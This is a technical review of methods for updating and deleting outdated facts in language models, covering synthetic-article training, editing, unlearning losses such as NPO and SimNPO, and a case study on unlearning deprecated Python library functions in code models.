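Training a model on question-answer pairs teaches it little about what follows from an event. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic news articles instead. To ensure that no model had seen the facts, they invented 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup, and checked them by hand for contradictions.

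The SYNAPSE method has two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes several articles of about 1,000 words on each event, from different points of view, and the model being updated trains on them as ordinary text. In the second, the model trains on pairs of answers. In some pairs, a correct answer with its reasoning is preferred to an outdated answer, an invented one or a needless refusal. In others, the preferred response is to decline a question that nobody could answer. Half of the final mixture is general training data, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

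After learning 542 facts with SYNAPSE, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.7% of the test questions correctly. The two methods that put the new facts in the prompt averaged 63.3%, and plain fine-tuning reached about 12%. SYNAPSE's advantage came mainly from questions about consequences, such as how a disaster would affect an economy. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better on simple questions, especially those about exact figures like wind speeds. SYNAPSE with ten retrieved facts in the prompt did best overall.

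Part of the gain on questions about consequences may come from answering more often. The prompt-based methods declined to answer 44% of those questions, and the scoring accepted any answer that named one relevant cause and the right trend. The invented events rarely conflict with a familiar older answer, so they test learning new facts more than replacing old ones.

Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of replacement, with 100 false facts about real subjects. Training only on the edited facts reduced accuracy on unaffected questions from 54% to 10%. Adding synthetic examples of unaffected questions restored it to 52%, and the model still answered 77% of new questions about the edits correctly. Anyone who trains updates into a model should include such examples.

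The method needs a lot of text. The 542 facts required 235,000 words of articles and 28,000 answer pairs, or about 52 pairs per fact. At that rate, WikiBigEdit's half a million facts would require about 26 million pairs. The largest test so far had 1,536 facts.

### Choosing a method

None of these methods reliably removes the old answer. Retrieval and separate LoRA adapters leave it in the original weights. UltraEdit and StableEdit change those weights, but their tests measure whether the model gives the new answer, not whether traces of the old one remain. If the old answer must be removed, it has to be deleted separately.

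The recommendations below combine these results with those on single edits. The boundaries are rough, because the studies used different models and scoring.

| Number of updates | Can answers take longer? | Must the old answer go? | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few dozen | Yes | No | Put the new facts in the prompt or a small document store |
| Up to a few dozen | No | No | Edit them in one batch and test with free generation |
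| Hundreds to about 100,000 | Yes | No | Retrieval, with end dates on old documents. For up to about 1,500 facts, add training on synthetic articles if users ask about consequences |
| Hundreds to about 100,000 | No | No | Fine-tune on the whole list in mixed order, with LoRA or in one late layer |
| More than 100,000 | Yes | No | Retrieval, with regular tests on older updates as the store grows |
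| More than 100,000 | No | No | LoRA with weight averaging, tested against UltraEdit or StableEdit |
| Any number | Either | Yes | Unlearn the old answer, remove or label the documents that contain it, and supply the new one separately |

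## Deleting a fact by unlearning

Some outdated answers need to go altogether, such as a withdrawn drug dose. Most unlearning methods train the model further on the forget set and the retain set together, to minimise

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss. In the table, p is the probability the model currently gives to the old answer, q is the probability the original model gave it, and n is the answer's length in tokens.

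| Method | Forget loss | Data needed besides the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | None |
| Gradient difference | log p | Retain examples with their right answers |
| KL-constrained ascent | log p | Retain text and a copy of the original model |
| Random-label tuning | −log(probability of a substitute answer) | Substitute answers, usually with retain examples |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/q)^β) | The original model's probabilities, usually with retain examples |
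| SimNPO | (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/n)) | Usually retain examples |
| Task-vector subtraction | −log p, then a subtraction of weights | A copy of the original weights |
| Representation disruption | Distance between hidden states and a random vector | Retain text and a copy of the original model |

### Gradient ascent and its restrained forms

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the usual loss instead of decreasing it, which lowers log p, the log-probability of the old answer. Because log p has no lower limit, training keeps changing the weights to make the old answer less probable, however improbable it already is.

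Researchers usually measure the result on the *TOFU* benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created it by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions about each. They trained models on all 200 authors, then tried to delete 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For each deleted question, they divide the average probability of five wrong answers by that of a reworded right answer. A statistical test compares these ratios with those of the retraining reference. They call the resulting p-value forget quality, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measures of what the model should have kept.

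In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent soon drives model utility to zero, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. When they deleted the model's knowledge of 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. A developer could stop training early, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

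Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on retain examples. This helps, but knowledge close to the deleted material still suffers most. When Maini and colleagues used it to delete 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge hardly changed. For an outdated office-holder, the retain set should therefore cover the neighbouring questions most at risk, such as who held the office before and dated questions whose right answer is still the old name.

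KL-constrained ascent penalises divergence from the original model's predictions on retain text. This doesn't require correct answers for that text, but it preserves whatever the original model predicted, including any other outdated facts there. The model can also collapse. After two passes over the data, one of Maini and colleagues' models answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running".

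### Training on a substitute answer

Random-label tuning keeps the ordinary loss but changes the answers. The idea comes from image classifiers. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes a version that gives the forget set new random labels on every pass, so the model can't memorise one wrong label. For language models, *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) uses randomly generated answers, while Maini and colleagues used 100 wordings of "I don't know".

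Unlike log p, this loss has a minimum, so it can't fall without limit. Its weakness is that a model can learn to begin its reply differently without losing the old answer. Hossain and Kagal ran four of these methods on the 10% deletion task and reported the probability of the deleted answers, averaged per token.

| | Probability of deleted answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining reference | 0.148 | 0.614 |
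| Gradient ascent | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.000 |
| KL-constrained ascent | 1 × 10⁻³³ | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.589 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 0.848 | 0.538 |

None of the four methods came close to the reference. A model never trained on facts about an author can still predict much of a sentence about that author, so the right probability for a deleted answer isn't zero. The three ascent methods pushed the probability far below the right level, while "I don't know" tuning left it too high. After that tuning, the model's written answers shared almost no wording with the deleted ones, but when the evaluator supplied the start of a deleted answer, the model still gave the rest a high probability.

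Models tuned to answer "I don't know" about a deleted fact can also give that answer to unrelated questions, as Zhang and colleagues saw with commonsense questions. For a withdrawn dose, "I don't know" is still a much safer training target than a random answer, which would teach the model a made-up dose.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' method, NPO, is preference training with only the worse answer of each pair, which here is the old one. Its loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

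w = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

At the start of training, p equals q, so the weight is 1. Suppose the original model gave "Keir Starmer" a probability of 0.60, and training has reduced it to 0.06. With β = 1, the weight is 2 × 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.60), or 0.18. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89.

| p as a share of q | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
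| 1/100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

If each step at full weight lowers log p by 0.01, gradient ascent takes about 230 steps to cut p to a tenth of its starting value and 1,380 to cut it to a millionth. NPO with β = 1 takes about 565 steps to reach a tenth, but 50 million to reach a millionth. With β = 0.1, it takes only about 2,200 steps to reach a millionth, so a small β offers little protection. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

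The model uses the same weights for other text, so further updates against an answer it has already lost do damage without any benefit. NPO mostly stops making these updates, which gives the retain loss more influence over the weights. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, where the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Collapse is much slower under NPO but still possible, because the weight it gives these updates never reaches zero.

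"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" reports that NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested on TOFU's 10% task that kept forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. Unexpectedly, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. The paper suggests that the retain loss may help the model keep the form of its answers while NPO removes the facts. The unlearned model wrote fluent but incorrect answers, as does a model retrained without the forgotten data. TOFU counts this as success, but a plausible false answer about a drug dose or who holds an office could mislead users, so NPO needs to be combined with training on a refusal or the new answer.

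NPO's slower pace also has a drawback. In the gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), NPO removed the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent did.

### Removing the comparison with the original model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces several of NPO's weaknesses to q. Because the weight starts near 1 for every example, NPO behaves like gradient ascent early in training and can already do harm at that stage. It also did worse on short answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 for the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 for the longer half. On strongly memorised examples, forget quality could fall to nearly zero. Both weaknesses matter for outdated facts, whose answers are often short names that the model has seen thousands of times.

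Their alternative, SimNPO, drops q and uses the average log-probability per token. The weight becomes

w = (1/n) × 2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n))

SimNPO gives short answers more weight than long ones. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.77 and β = 1, a two-token name gets a weight of about 0.44 and a 20-token sentence gets 0.044. SimNPO can run without a retain loss, as in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), but Fan and colleagues combine it with one.

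When deleting 5% of TOFU's authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79. Utility fell from 0.62 to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO, but these scores understate the damage. On questions about authors the models should have remembered, word overlap with the right answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and 0.47 with NPO.

News articles are closer to the problem of outdated facts. Fan and colleagues also used the MUSE benchmark, which tests a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on deleted news articles. It measures separately whether the model can continue an article word for word and whether it can answer questions about it.

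| MUSE News | Copying deleted articles | Questions about deleted articles | Questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retraining reference | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 77.4 | 58.8 | 47.9 |

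NPO almost eliminated copying but left most of the knowledge, and it lowered the model's score on articles it should have kept by nearly a third. SimNPO removed more of the knowledge and preserved more of that score, but it was still far from the reference on both. Both methods would have passed a test that checked only whether the model still recited the articles, but removing outdated facts requires removing the knowledge itself.

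### Subtracting what the model memorised

A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that subtracting this vector from the original weights makes the model worse at the fine-tuned task, with little effect on other tasks. A developer can use this to delete a fact without gradient ascent, by training a copy of the model to memorise the old answer and then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights.

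Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, add a KL penalty while the copy memorises, so that its predictions on retain text stay put and the difference in weights reflects mainly the forget set. They then compute

new weights = (1 + α) × original weights − α × memorising copy's weights

If a weight is 2.0 in the original and 2.1 in the copy, α = 4 subtracts four times the difference from the original, giving 1.6. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, raising α from 0.5 to 4 improved forget quality from 0.015 to 0.063, but at α = 8 it fell to 0.032. Averaging successive versions of the unlearned model during training gave the best result, 0.068, without loss of utility. Plain task-vector subtraction scored 0.007.

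These scores barely pass the 0.05 threshold and don't show that the method beats NPO in general. Huang and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.007 for NPO, while Fan and colleagues measured 0.79 on the 5% task. Scores evidently depend a great deal on each paper's training setup.

Subtraction assumes that a model responds roughly linearly to changes in its weights, so that reversing the changes made by learning causes forgetting. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that networks are highly nonlinear and that this assumption holds only approximately. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured the limit in image models, using vectors from other models. Subtracting half the vector lowered performance by 23.0 points on the targeted task and by at most 1.7 on either of two control tasks. Subtracting the full vector lowered it by 35.2 points and at most 6.7,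 respectively. When more than the full vector was subtracted, the targeted and control tasks got worse at the same rate.

Subtraction also failed in the MUSE results, where the model copied the deleted news articles *more* than before and copied the benchmark's books nearly as much as the original model did. Perhaps a model that can already recite a text has little left to learn from it, so the vector hardly points towards that text. If so, subtraction will work poorly on the outdated facts the model knows best.

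### Disrupting the hidden states

Representation disruption leaves the answer's probability alone and targets the hidden states that lead to it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the best-known version, RMU, which pushes the hidden state of every token in the forget text towards the same random vector. With h for the hidden state at a chosen layer and h₀ for its value in the original model, the loss is

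‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length one and c scales it. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless input regardless of the text, so they can't use it to find the answer. The method works with plain documents and doesn't need question-answer pairs. A variant called adaptive RMU sets the target's size based on the length of the original hidden state.

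RMU suits whole topics, such as hazardous biology, better than single outdated facts. If the forget text is "The British prime minister is Keir Starmer" and the retain text is "The British prime minister in March 2025 was Keir Starmer", the hidden states for the first four words are identical, because the model reads from left to right. The loss then pushes those states towards the random vector while also penalising them for moving. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for being unselective, and tries to disrupt only the features that matter most for the forget text. That may help with neighbouring topics, but it can't separate two identical hidden states.

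In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random target vector with vectors that represent concepts, and found that this also changed the unlearned model's truthfulness, sentiment and tendency to refuse. A target that encourages refusal might suit the removal of a withdrawn dose, but the developer would have to check what else had changed. In Huang and colleagues' TOFU comparison, RMU preserved the model's utility but reached a forget quality of only 0.021.

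### Editing towards a neutral answer

An editing method can delete a fact by replacing the original answer with one that contains no information. Hossain and Kagal tried three kinds of replacement answer on the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% forget set: the word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and an evasive reply written by GPT-4 that acknowledged the topic. They used three editing methods: ROME; WISE, which stores edits in a side memory; and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

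Only two of the nine combinations passed the forget-quality test. One was ROME with "dummy", the edit described earlier that badly damaged the rest of the model. The other was IKE with wrong answers, which scored 0.249 and kept a utility of 0.473, but IKE deletes nothing because it doesn't change the weights. With the longer targets, ROME left the model unable to answer many questions. This damage may be due more to the number of edits than to the idea of deletion, since Thede and colleagues also saw ROME collapse within a few hundred ordinary edits.

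Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, designed an editor specifically for deletion. Its target is the token that marks the end of a text, so the model should simply stop. It also blocks the old output explicitly. Let the columns of M be what a layer's matrix W produced for the facts to delete. The method builds a projection P that removes those directions, so MᵀP = 0, and replaces W with

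W′ = PDW

It chooses D to bring the outputs for the deleted facts close to the neutral target while preserving the outputs for 100,000 sampled pieces of general text. The projection acts on outputs and applies to every input, whereas AlphaEdit uses a projection to protect chosen inputs from the edit.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, W is the identity matrix and the key (0.6, 0.8) produces the output (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that output gives P = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]. Before D makes its adjustment, the output for that key becomes (0, 0). The output for the key (1, 0), which belongs to another fact, changes from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). Lin and colleagues argue that such losses are small when a developer deletes a few facts from a layer with thousands of dimensions. For larger batches, they use a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, that penalises overlap with the old outputs instead of forbidding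 it.

The experiments deleted 1,000 facts at a time from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The first, third and fourth columns below give the remaining score for the old answers, which is their average probability. The second column gives accuracy on neighbouring facts in CounterFact.

| Method | CounterFact: old answers | CounterFact: neighbours | ZsRE: old answers | MQuAKE: old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
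| Before deletion | 22.1% | 20.6% | 33.8% | 48.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| MEMIT | 13.8% | 17.8% | 29.8% | 26.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4% | 15.7% | 27.7% | 24.7% |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.6% |

On CounterFact, the old answers disappeared, although 5.1% remained on reworded questions and accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by two-fifths. Most of the old score remained on ZsRE, and about half on MQuAKE. ZeroUnlearn-GD was hardly better there than AlphaEdit with the same neutral target, so blocking the old output seems to add little. Results were similar on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, where deleting facts at the first level of difficulty reduced the score from 39.7% to 35.7%.

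It's hard to say how bad the remaining 25% is, because Lin and colleagues had no model retrained without these facts to compare against. Such a model would still guess some answers correctly, so part of the 25% may be guesswork, and zero may be too low a target. The baseline results are also somewhat suspect. ROME reduced the CounterFact score only from 22.1% to 21.9%, although it overwrites single facts reliably in other studies. In a separate test with 50 facts, NPO left 17.0% and ZeroUnlearn 0.4%, but NPO had no retain set.

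The choice of neutral answer made little difference. With 50 CounterFact facts, the remaining score was 0.4% for the end-of-text token, 1.0% for "I don't know" and 0.2% for "Hello". The formula doesn't require a neutral target, so a developer could presumably use the new answer and replace Starmer with Burnham in one step, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this. A low score for the old answer wouldn't prove that the fact was deleted, since knowledge can survive in forms that such questions don't test.

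### Asking the model to forget

A prompt can also tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with 1,667 examples of three kinds. The factual examples are questions such as who was US president as of 2022. The semantic ones are about what a word meant before it gained a new sense, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The counterfactual ones call for a prediction that later events proved wrong. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

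DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. The semantic scoring was lenient because it counted any shift towards the older meaning as a success. These results suggest that the models could withhold a later fact when asked about it directly, but still relied on it when it affected the answer only indirectly.

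Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 48–53%, compared with 12–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The low average is therefore a poor guide to current models, most of which reason this way. Even so, later events influenced more than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Such a prompt is useful for questions about the past, or for testing forecasts of events that the model has already read about. It can't remove an outdated fact, because it doesn't change the weights. It also leads the model to older answers, when the aim is to remove them. To stop a model from naming Starmer as prime minister, the prompt would have to set a date before July 2024, and the model should then name Sunak.

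## A worked case: outdated software functions

Models that complete programmers' code also hold outdated facts. A programming library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its maintainers often replace old functions with new ones. They usually deprecate an old function first, advising against its use but leaving it in place for a while. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has deprecated `torch.svd()` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd()`, but a model trained on older code may still write `torch.svd()`.

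In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested eight unlearning methods and one editing method on outdated software functions. Their study covers most of the removal process, from finding which outdated functions a model uses to measuring the side effects of removing them.

### A record of what replaced what

Code makes a clean test because libraries publish their changes. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, collected 830 replacements from the release notes of 33 libraries, each with the old name, the new name and the release that announced the change. Only 38 of 165 sampled releases had a section on deprecations, so they also had to search the notes for words such as "instead". With this record, a simple program can check a model's answer by searching for the old and new names.

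In He and Xiao's data, 68.6% of calls to deprecated functions kept working after the deprecation notice, at least for a time. By August 2025, maintainers had removed the original definition or the old call had stopped working in 753 of the 830 cases. A project that runs on an older release may still need the old function, just as "Starmer" is still the right answer to a question about March 2025. Liu and colleagues don't test whether the treated models can still supply the old function.

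### Several completions can be acceptable

A programmer can often write the next line of code in several ways, whereas a question such as who is the UK's prime minister has only one current answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the code has to check whether an object has reached its goal position. Out of five completions, the original model used the deprecated `torch.norm` in one and its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, in another. The other three used functions such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`, which measure closeness differently but could also work.

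Liu and colleagues prefer unlearning to editing here because unlearning doesn't prescribe a single replacement and can leave the alternatives intact. But they didn't run the completed programs, so some of the alternatives they want to preserve may not work.

### Choosing the cases

Their benchmark, MUDAPIBench, starts from 145 verified replacements in eight Python libraries:

1. Liu and colleagues found 65,596 pieces of public code that call one of the new functions, and cut each piece off just before the call.
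2. Each model completed each piece five times, with some randomness (a temperature of 0.8).
3. They kept a case for a model only if at least one of its five completions contained the old function. This left 81 of the 145 replacements.
4. They used about half of the cases for unlearning and held out the rest for testing.
5. For the retain set, they took one of the model's own five completions for each training case, choosing the function it had used most often apart from the old one.

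For Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 3 billion parameters, this gave 3,043 training cases and 3,012 held-out ones. The third step is worth copying, because training a model to stop doing something it never does can only cause damage. That step also makes the starting rate of old functions high by design, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the model would use them in ordinary work.

### What each method gained and destroyed

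The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's results on the training cases. The original model also used other functions in a given context, and the last column gives the share of these that reappeared in five new completions after treatment.

| Method | Old function | Recommended function | Other functions recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 33.53% | 19.61% | – |
| Gradient difference | 5.42% | 35.30% | 36.59% |
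| NPO | 13.14% | 27.39% | 35.97% |
| Random-label tuning | 0.03% | 0.07% | 16.28% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.80% | 88.01% | 5.14% |

Gradient difference removed about five-sixths of the uses of outdated functions and did almost exactly as well on the held-out cases, so the model hadn't just memorised which contexts to avoid. The model also learned to favour the recommended function. That function's share rose to 35.30%, compared with about 28% if the lost uses had spread over the alternatives in their original proportions. The extra rise was presumably because many of the retain examples contained the recommended function.

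The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods because, as Liu and colleagues describe them, only gradient difference and KL-constrained ascent trained on the retain set. Developers normally add a retain loss to NPO too. The result is good evidence for using the model's own acceptable completions as retain examples, but weaker evidence that gradient difference has the best forget loss.

Random-label tuning removed the old function along with nearly everything else. In the goal-position example, four of the tuned model's five completions were empty. Even the 16.28% recall is doubtful, because recall on the held-out cases was 15.79% overall but at most 2.2% in each of the four libraries that Liu and colleagues report separately.

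AdaLoRA-L succeeded in making the recommended function by far the most common choice. In the goal-position example, all five completions used `torch.linalg.norm`. But it also reduced variety, and the edited model recalled only 5.14% of the other functions.

Gradient difference's loss should be measured by comparing its 36.59% with an untreated model's score, not with 100%, because five new random completions from an untreated model would also miss some of the functions in the first five. Liu and colleagues don't report that baseline, but NPO, which changed the model much less, scored about the same, so the ceiling may not be far above 37%.

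### Side effects on unrelated code

For each training case, Liu and colleagues also found five similar pieces of code that used neither the old function nor its replacement. They checked whether the treated model still chose the same function there as it had before treatment. They measured general programming ability with HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems scored by running the answers.

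| Method, on Qwen2.5-Coder | Same function on unrelated code | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | – | 51.83% |
| Gradient difference | 95.24% | 51.22% |
| NPO | 91.63% | 53.05% |
| Random-label tuning | 50.04% | 0.61% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 42.99% | 4.26% |

Gradient difference appears excellent on this model but was less precise on the other two. It kept the same function in 85.16% of unrelated cases on StarCoder2 and 76.45% on DeepSeek-Coder. NPO kept it in 99.66% and 87.93%, but left the old function in 15.09% and 14.11% of completions, compared with 3.84% and 2.03% for gradient difference. A developer who cares more about stability than about removing the last few old functions could reasonably choose NPO.

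The collapse of AdaLoRA-L is surprising because its designers had reported almost no damage. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, built it to fix the side effects of AdaLoRA, the LoRA variant that gives more trainable parameters to the more important matrices. For each old function, AdaLoRA-L measures how strongly each layer affects the probability of the new one. The score for layer i is the average squared gradient of its n editable weights:

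Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

Here L is the loss on the new function's tokens. Layers that score highly for every function probably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L freezes them. It then edits the layers that matter most for the function in question. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it froze eight of the 36 layers and edited eight.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of unchanged functions on unrelated code from 49.2% to 88.1%, and the HumanEval score barely changed (46.3%, against 46.9% before editing). The most likely reason for the difference is the number of edits. Lin and colleagues report side effects per single edit, while Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to large-scale, repeated editing. ROME also works well for one fact but breaks down after a few hundred. Poor implementation is a less likely explanation, since Lin is an author of both studies.

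Some of the change in DeepSeek-Coder that Liu and colleagues attribute to unlearning may be noise. Lin and colleagues' unedited DeepSeek-Coder chose the same function as before only 86.4% of the time, because its outputs varied between runs even without deliberate randomness.

### Some libraries are harder than others

After gradient difference, old SciPy functions were much more persistent than old TensorFlow functions in the held-out cases.

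| Old function after gradient difference | SciPy | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 21.16% | 2.40% |
| StarCoder2 | 13.97% | 1.82% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 16.19% | 0.54% |

Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the models already knew the TensorFlow replacements better than the SciPy ones. Before treatment, Qwen2.5-Coder used the recommended function in 33.78% of TensorFlow completions but only 4.06% of SciPy completions. Its SciPy retain examples must therefore rarely have contained the new function, and after treatment the model still used it in only 6.38% of completions. The SciPy percentages also imply that this model was tested on only about 69 held-out contexts, so they are less certain than the overall results.

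An average over all libraries would have hidden this, so a developer should report results for each library. The developer may also need to write retain examples by hand where the model rarely produces the new function on its own.

### Functions deprecated after the cutoff

In all of Qwen2.5-Coder's cases, the old functions were deprecated before the model's knowledge cutoff, so they are anachronisms in the sense used for office-holders. The main results therefore provide little evidence about changes that a model has never seen.

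Of the other two models, StarCoder2 has three functions deprecated after its cutoff, with 115 training cases, and DeepSeek-Coder has seven, with 246. Liu and colleagues applied gradient difference to both models and averaged the results over training and held-out cases.

| After gradient difference | Old function | Recommended function |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, deprecated before the cutoff | 3.47% | 15.42% |
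| StarCoder2, deprecated after the cutoff | 16.01% | 2.26% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, deprecated before the cutoff | 1.67% | 19.68% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, deprecated after the cutoff | 12.22% | 17.39% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training data. If maintainers deprecated a function before the cutoff, the data may show its use declining and its replacement spreading, so unlearning continues a shift the model has already partly learned. If the deprecation came later, the data contains only code written while the function was still valid.

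That is plausible, but three and seven functions are too few to separate the effect of the date from other differences between the functions, such as their library. Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the model used the old functions in each group before treatment. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison for AdaLoRA-L on DeepSeek-Coder, with six functions deprecated after the cutoff. Edits for these functions worked about as well as the others on the original prompts but carried over slightly less well to new contexts. Until someone repeats the test with more functions, developers should check post-cutoff changes separately and expect to supply examples of the new function.

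### Has the model forgotten the function?

Liu and colleagues count how often the old function appears when a model completes code normally. They don't test whether it comes back after further training, or measure how often a model trained without ever seeing the function would use it.

Liu and colleagues compare the model's hidden states before and after unlearning. Gradient difference barely changed them, while random-label tuning changed them a great deal. Liu and colleagues see the small change as a sign of controlled forgetting, but we would also expect a small change if the model still had the knowledge and had only learned not to use it. All the unlearning methods also used LoRA updates, which can be reversed if they are stored separately.

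The models are also small, at 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, which kept the computing requirements low. Gradient difference took 8.3 hours on average and less than 14 GB of memory on one graphics card. Larger models may have learned more alternatives and lose less when one is removed, but this study isn't enough to confirm that.

### PROD: redistributing the probability

In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that when existing methods made a model forget a set of copyrighted files, the model lost more than 60% of its programming ability. They designed a method specifically for code, called PROD, which trains the model to match a complete set of probabilities instead of only lowering the probability of the old answer.

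Suppose that after "torch." the original model gives "norm" a probability of 0.50, "linalg" 0.30, "abs" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. PROD sets "norm" to zero and rescales the rest to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It then keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8, here "linalg" and "abs", and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. The model trains towards these fixed targets.

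Jiang and colleagues found that PROD was only slightly better than NPO at forgetting deprecated functions while preserving programming ability, but far better with copyrighted code. Their sample of deprecated functions is also rough, because they chose a middle version of each package and treated the functions in earlier examples as outdated. Some of those functions may never have been deprecated.

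PROD did worse in the later study. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it left the old function in 12.85% of completions, lowered the recommended one's share from 19.61% to 14.81%, and kept the same function in only 76.05% of unrelated cases. The recommended function may have become less frequent because the two calls share tokens. If the text to forget is `torch.norm(x)`, PROD suppresses both "torch" and "norm", which also makes `torch.linalg.norm(x)` less likely.

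Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, got a different result on StarCoder2, mostly in contexts where programmers had used the old function. PROD made the recommended function more common there, but the share of completions with neither function nearly doubled. Their method, CURE, adds a second loss to PROD:

−log σ(a − b)

Here a is the average log-probability per token of a completion with the new function, b is the same average for a completion with the old function, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new completion becomes more probable relative to the old one.

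| StarCoder2 | Old function | Recommended function | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| PROD | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

Tran and colleagues count "neither" as a failure, while Liu and colleagues would accept some of those completions as alternatives. Neither team ran the completed code, so we can't tell how many of PROD's 69.7% were usable. CURE is the safer choice when the library has one clear replacement. It reduced general ability, measured by the share of HumanEval problems solved, from 18.03% to 15.23%, but PROD alone reduced it further, to 14.51%.

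### Correcting the output instead

A coding tool can also correct the model's output without changing the model. The REPLACEAPI method searches each completion for function names on a list of old ones. When it finds one, it deletes that name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and has the model continue from there. Lin and colleagues compared it with AdaLoRA-L on Qwen2.5-Coder.

| | AdaLoRA-L | REPLACEAPI |
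|---|---|---|
| New function, on the edited prompts | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| New function, in other contexts | 74.3% | 97.2% |
| Whole line correct, on the edited prompts | 63.9% | 22.8% |
| Whole line correct, in other contexts | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| Same function on unrelated code | 88.1% | 99.2% |
| Time per completion | 1.56 seconds | 3.31 seconds |

Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is better at getting the function's parameters right. The third row supports this, but AdaLoRA-L had trained on the correct line for exactly those prompts. Its advantage disappears in other contexts, so memorisation probably explains much of it.

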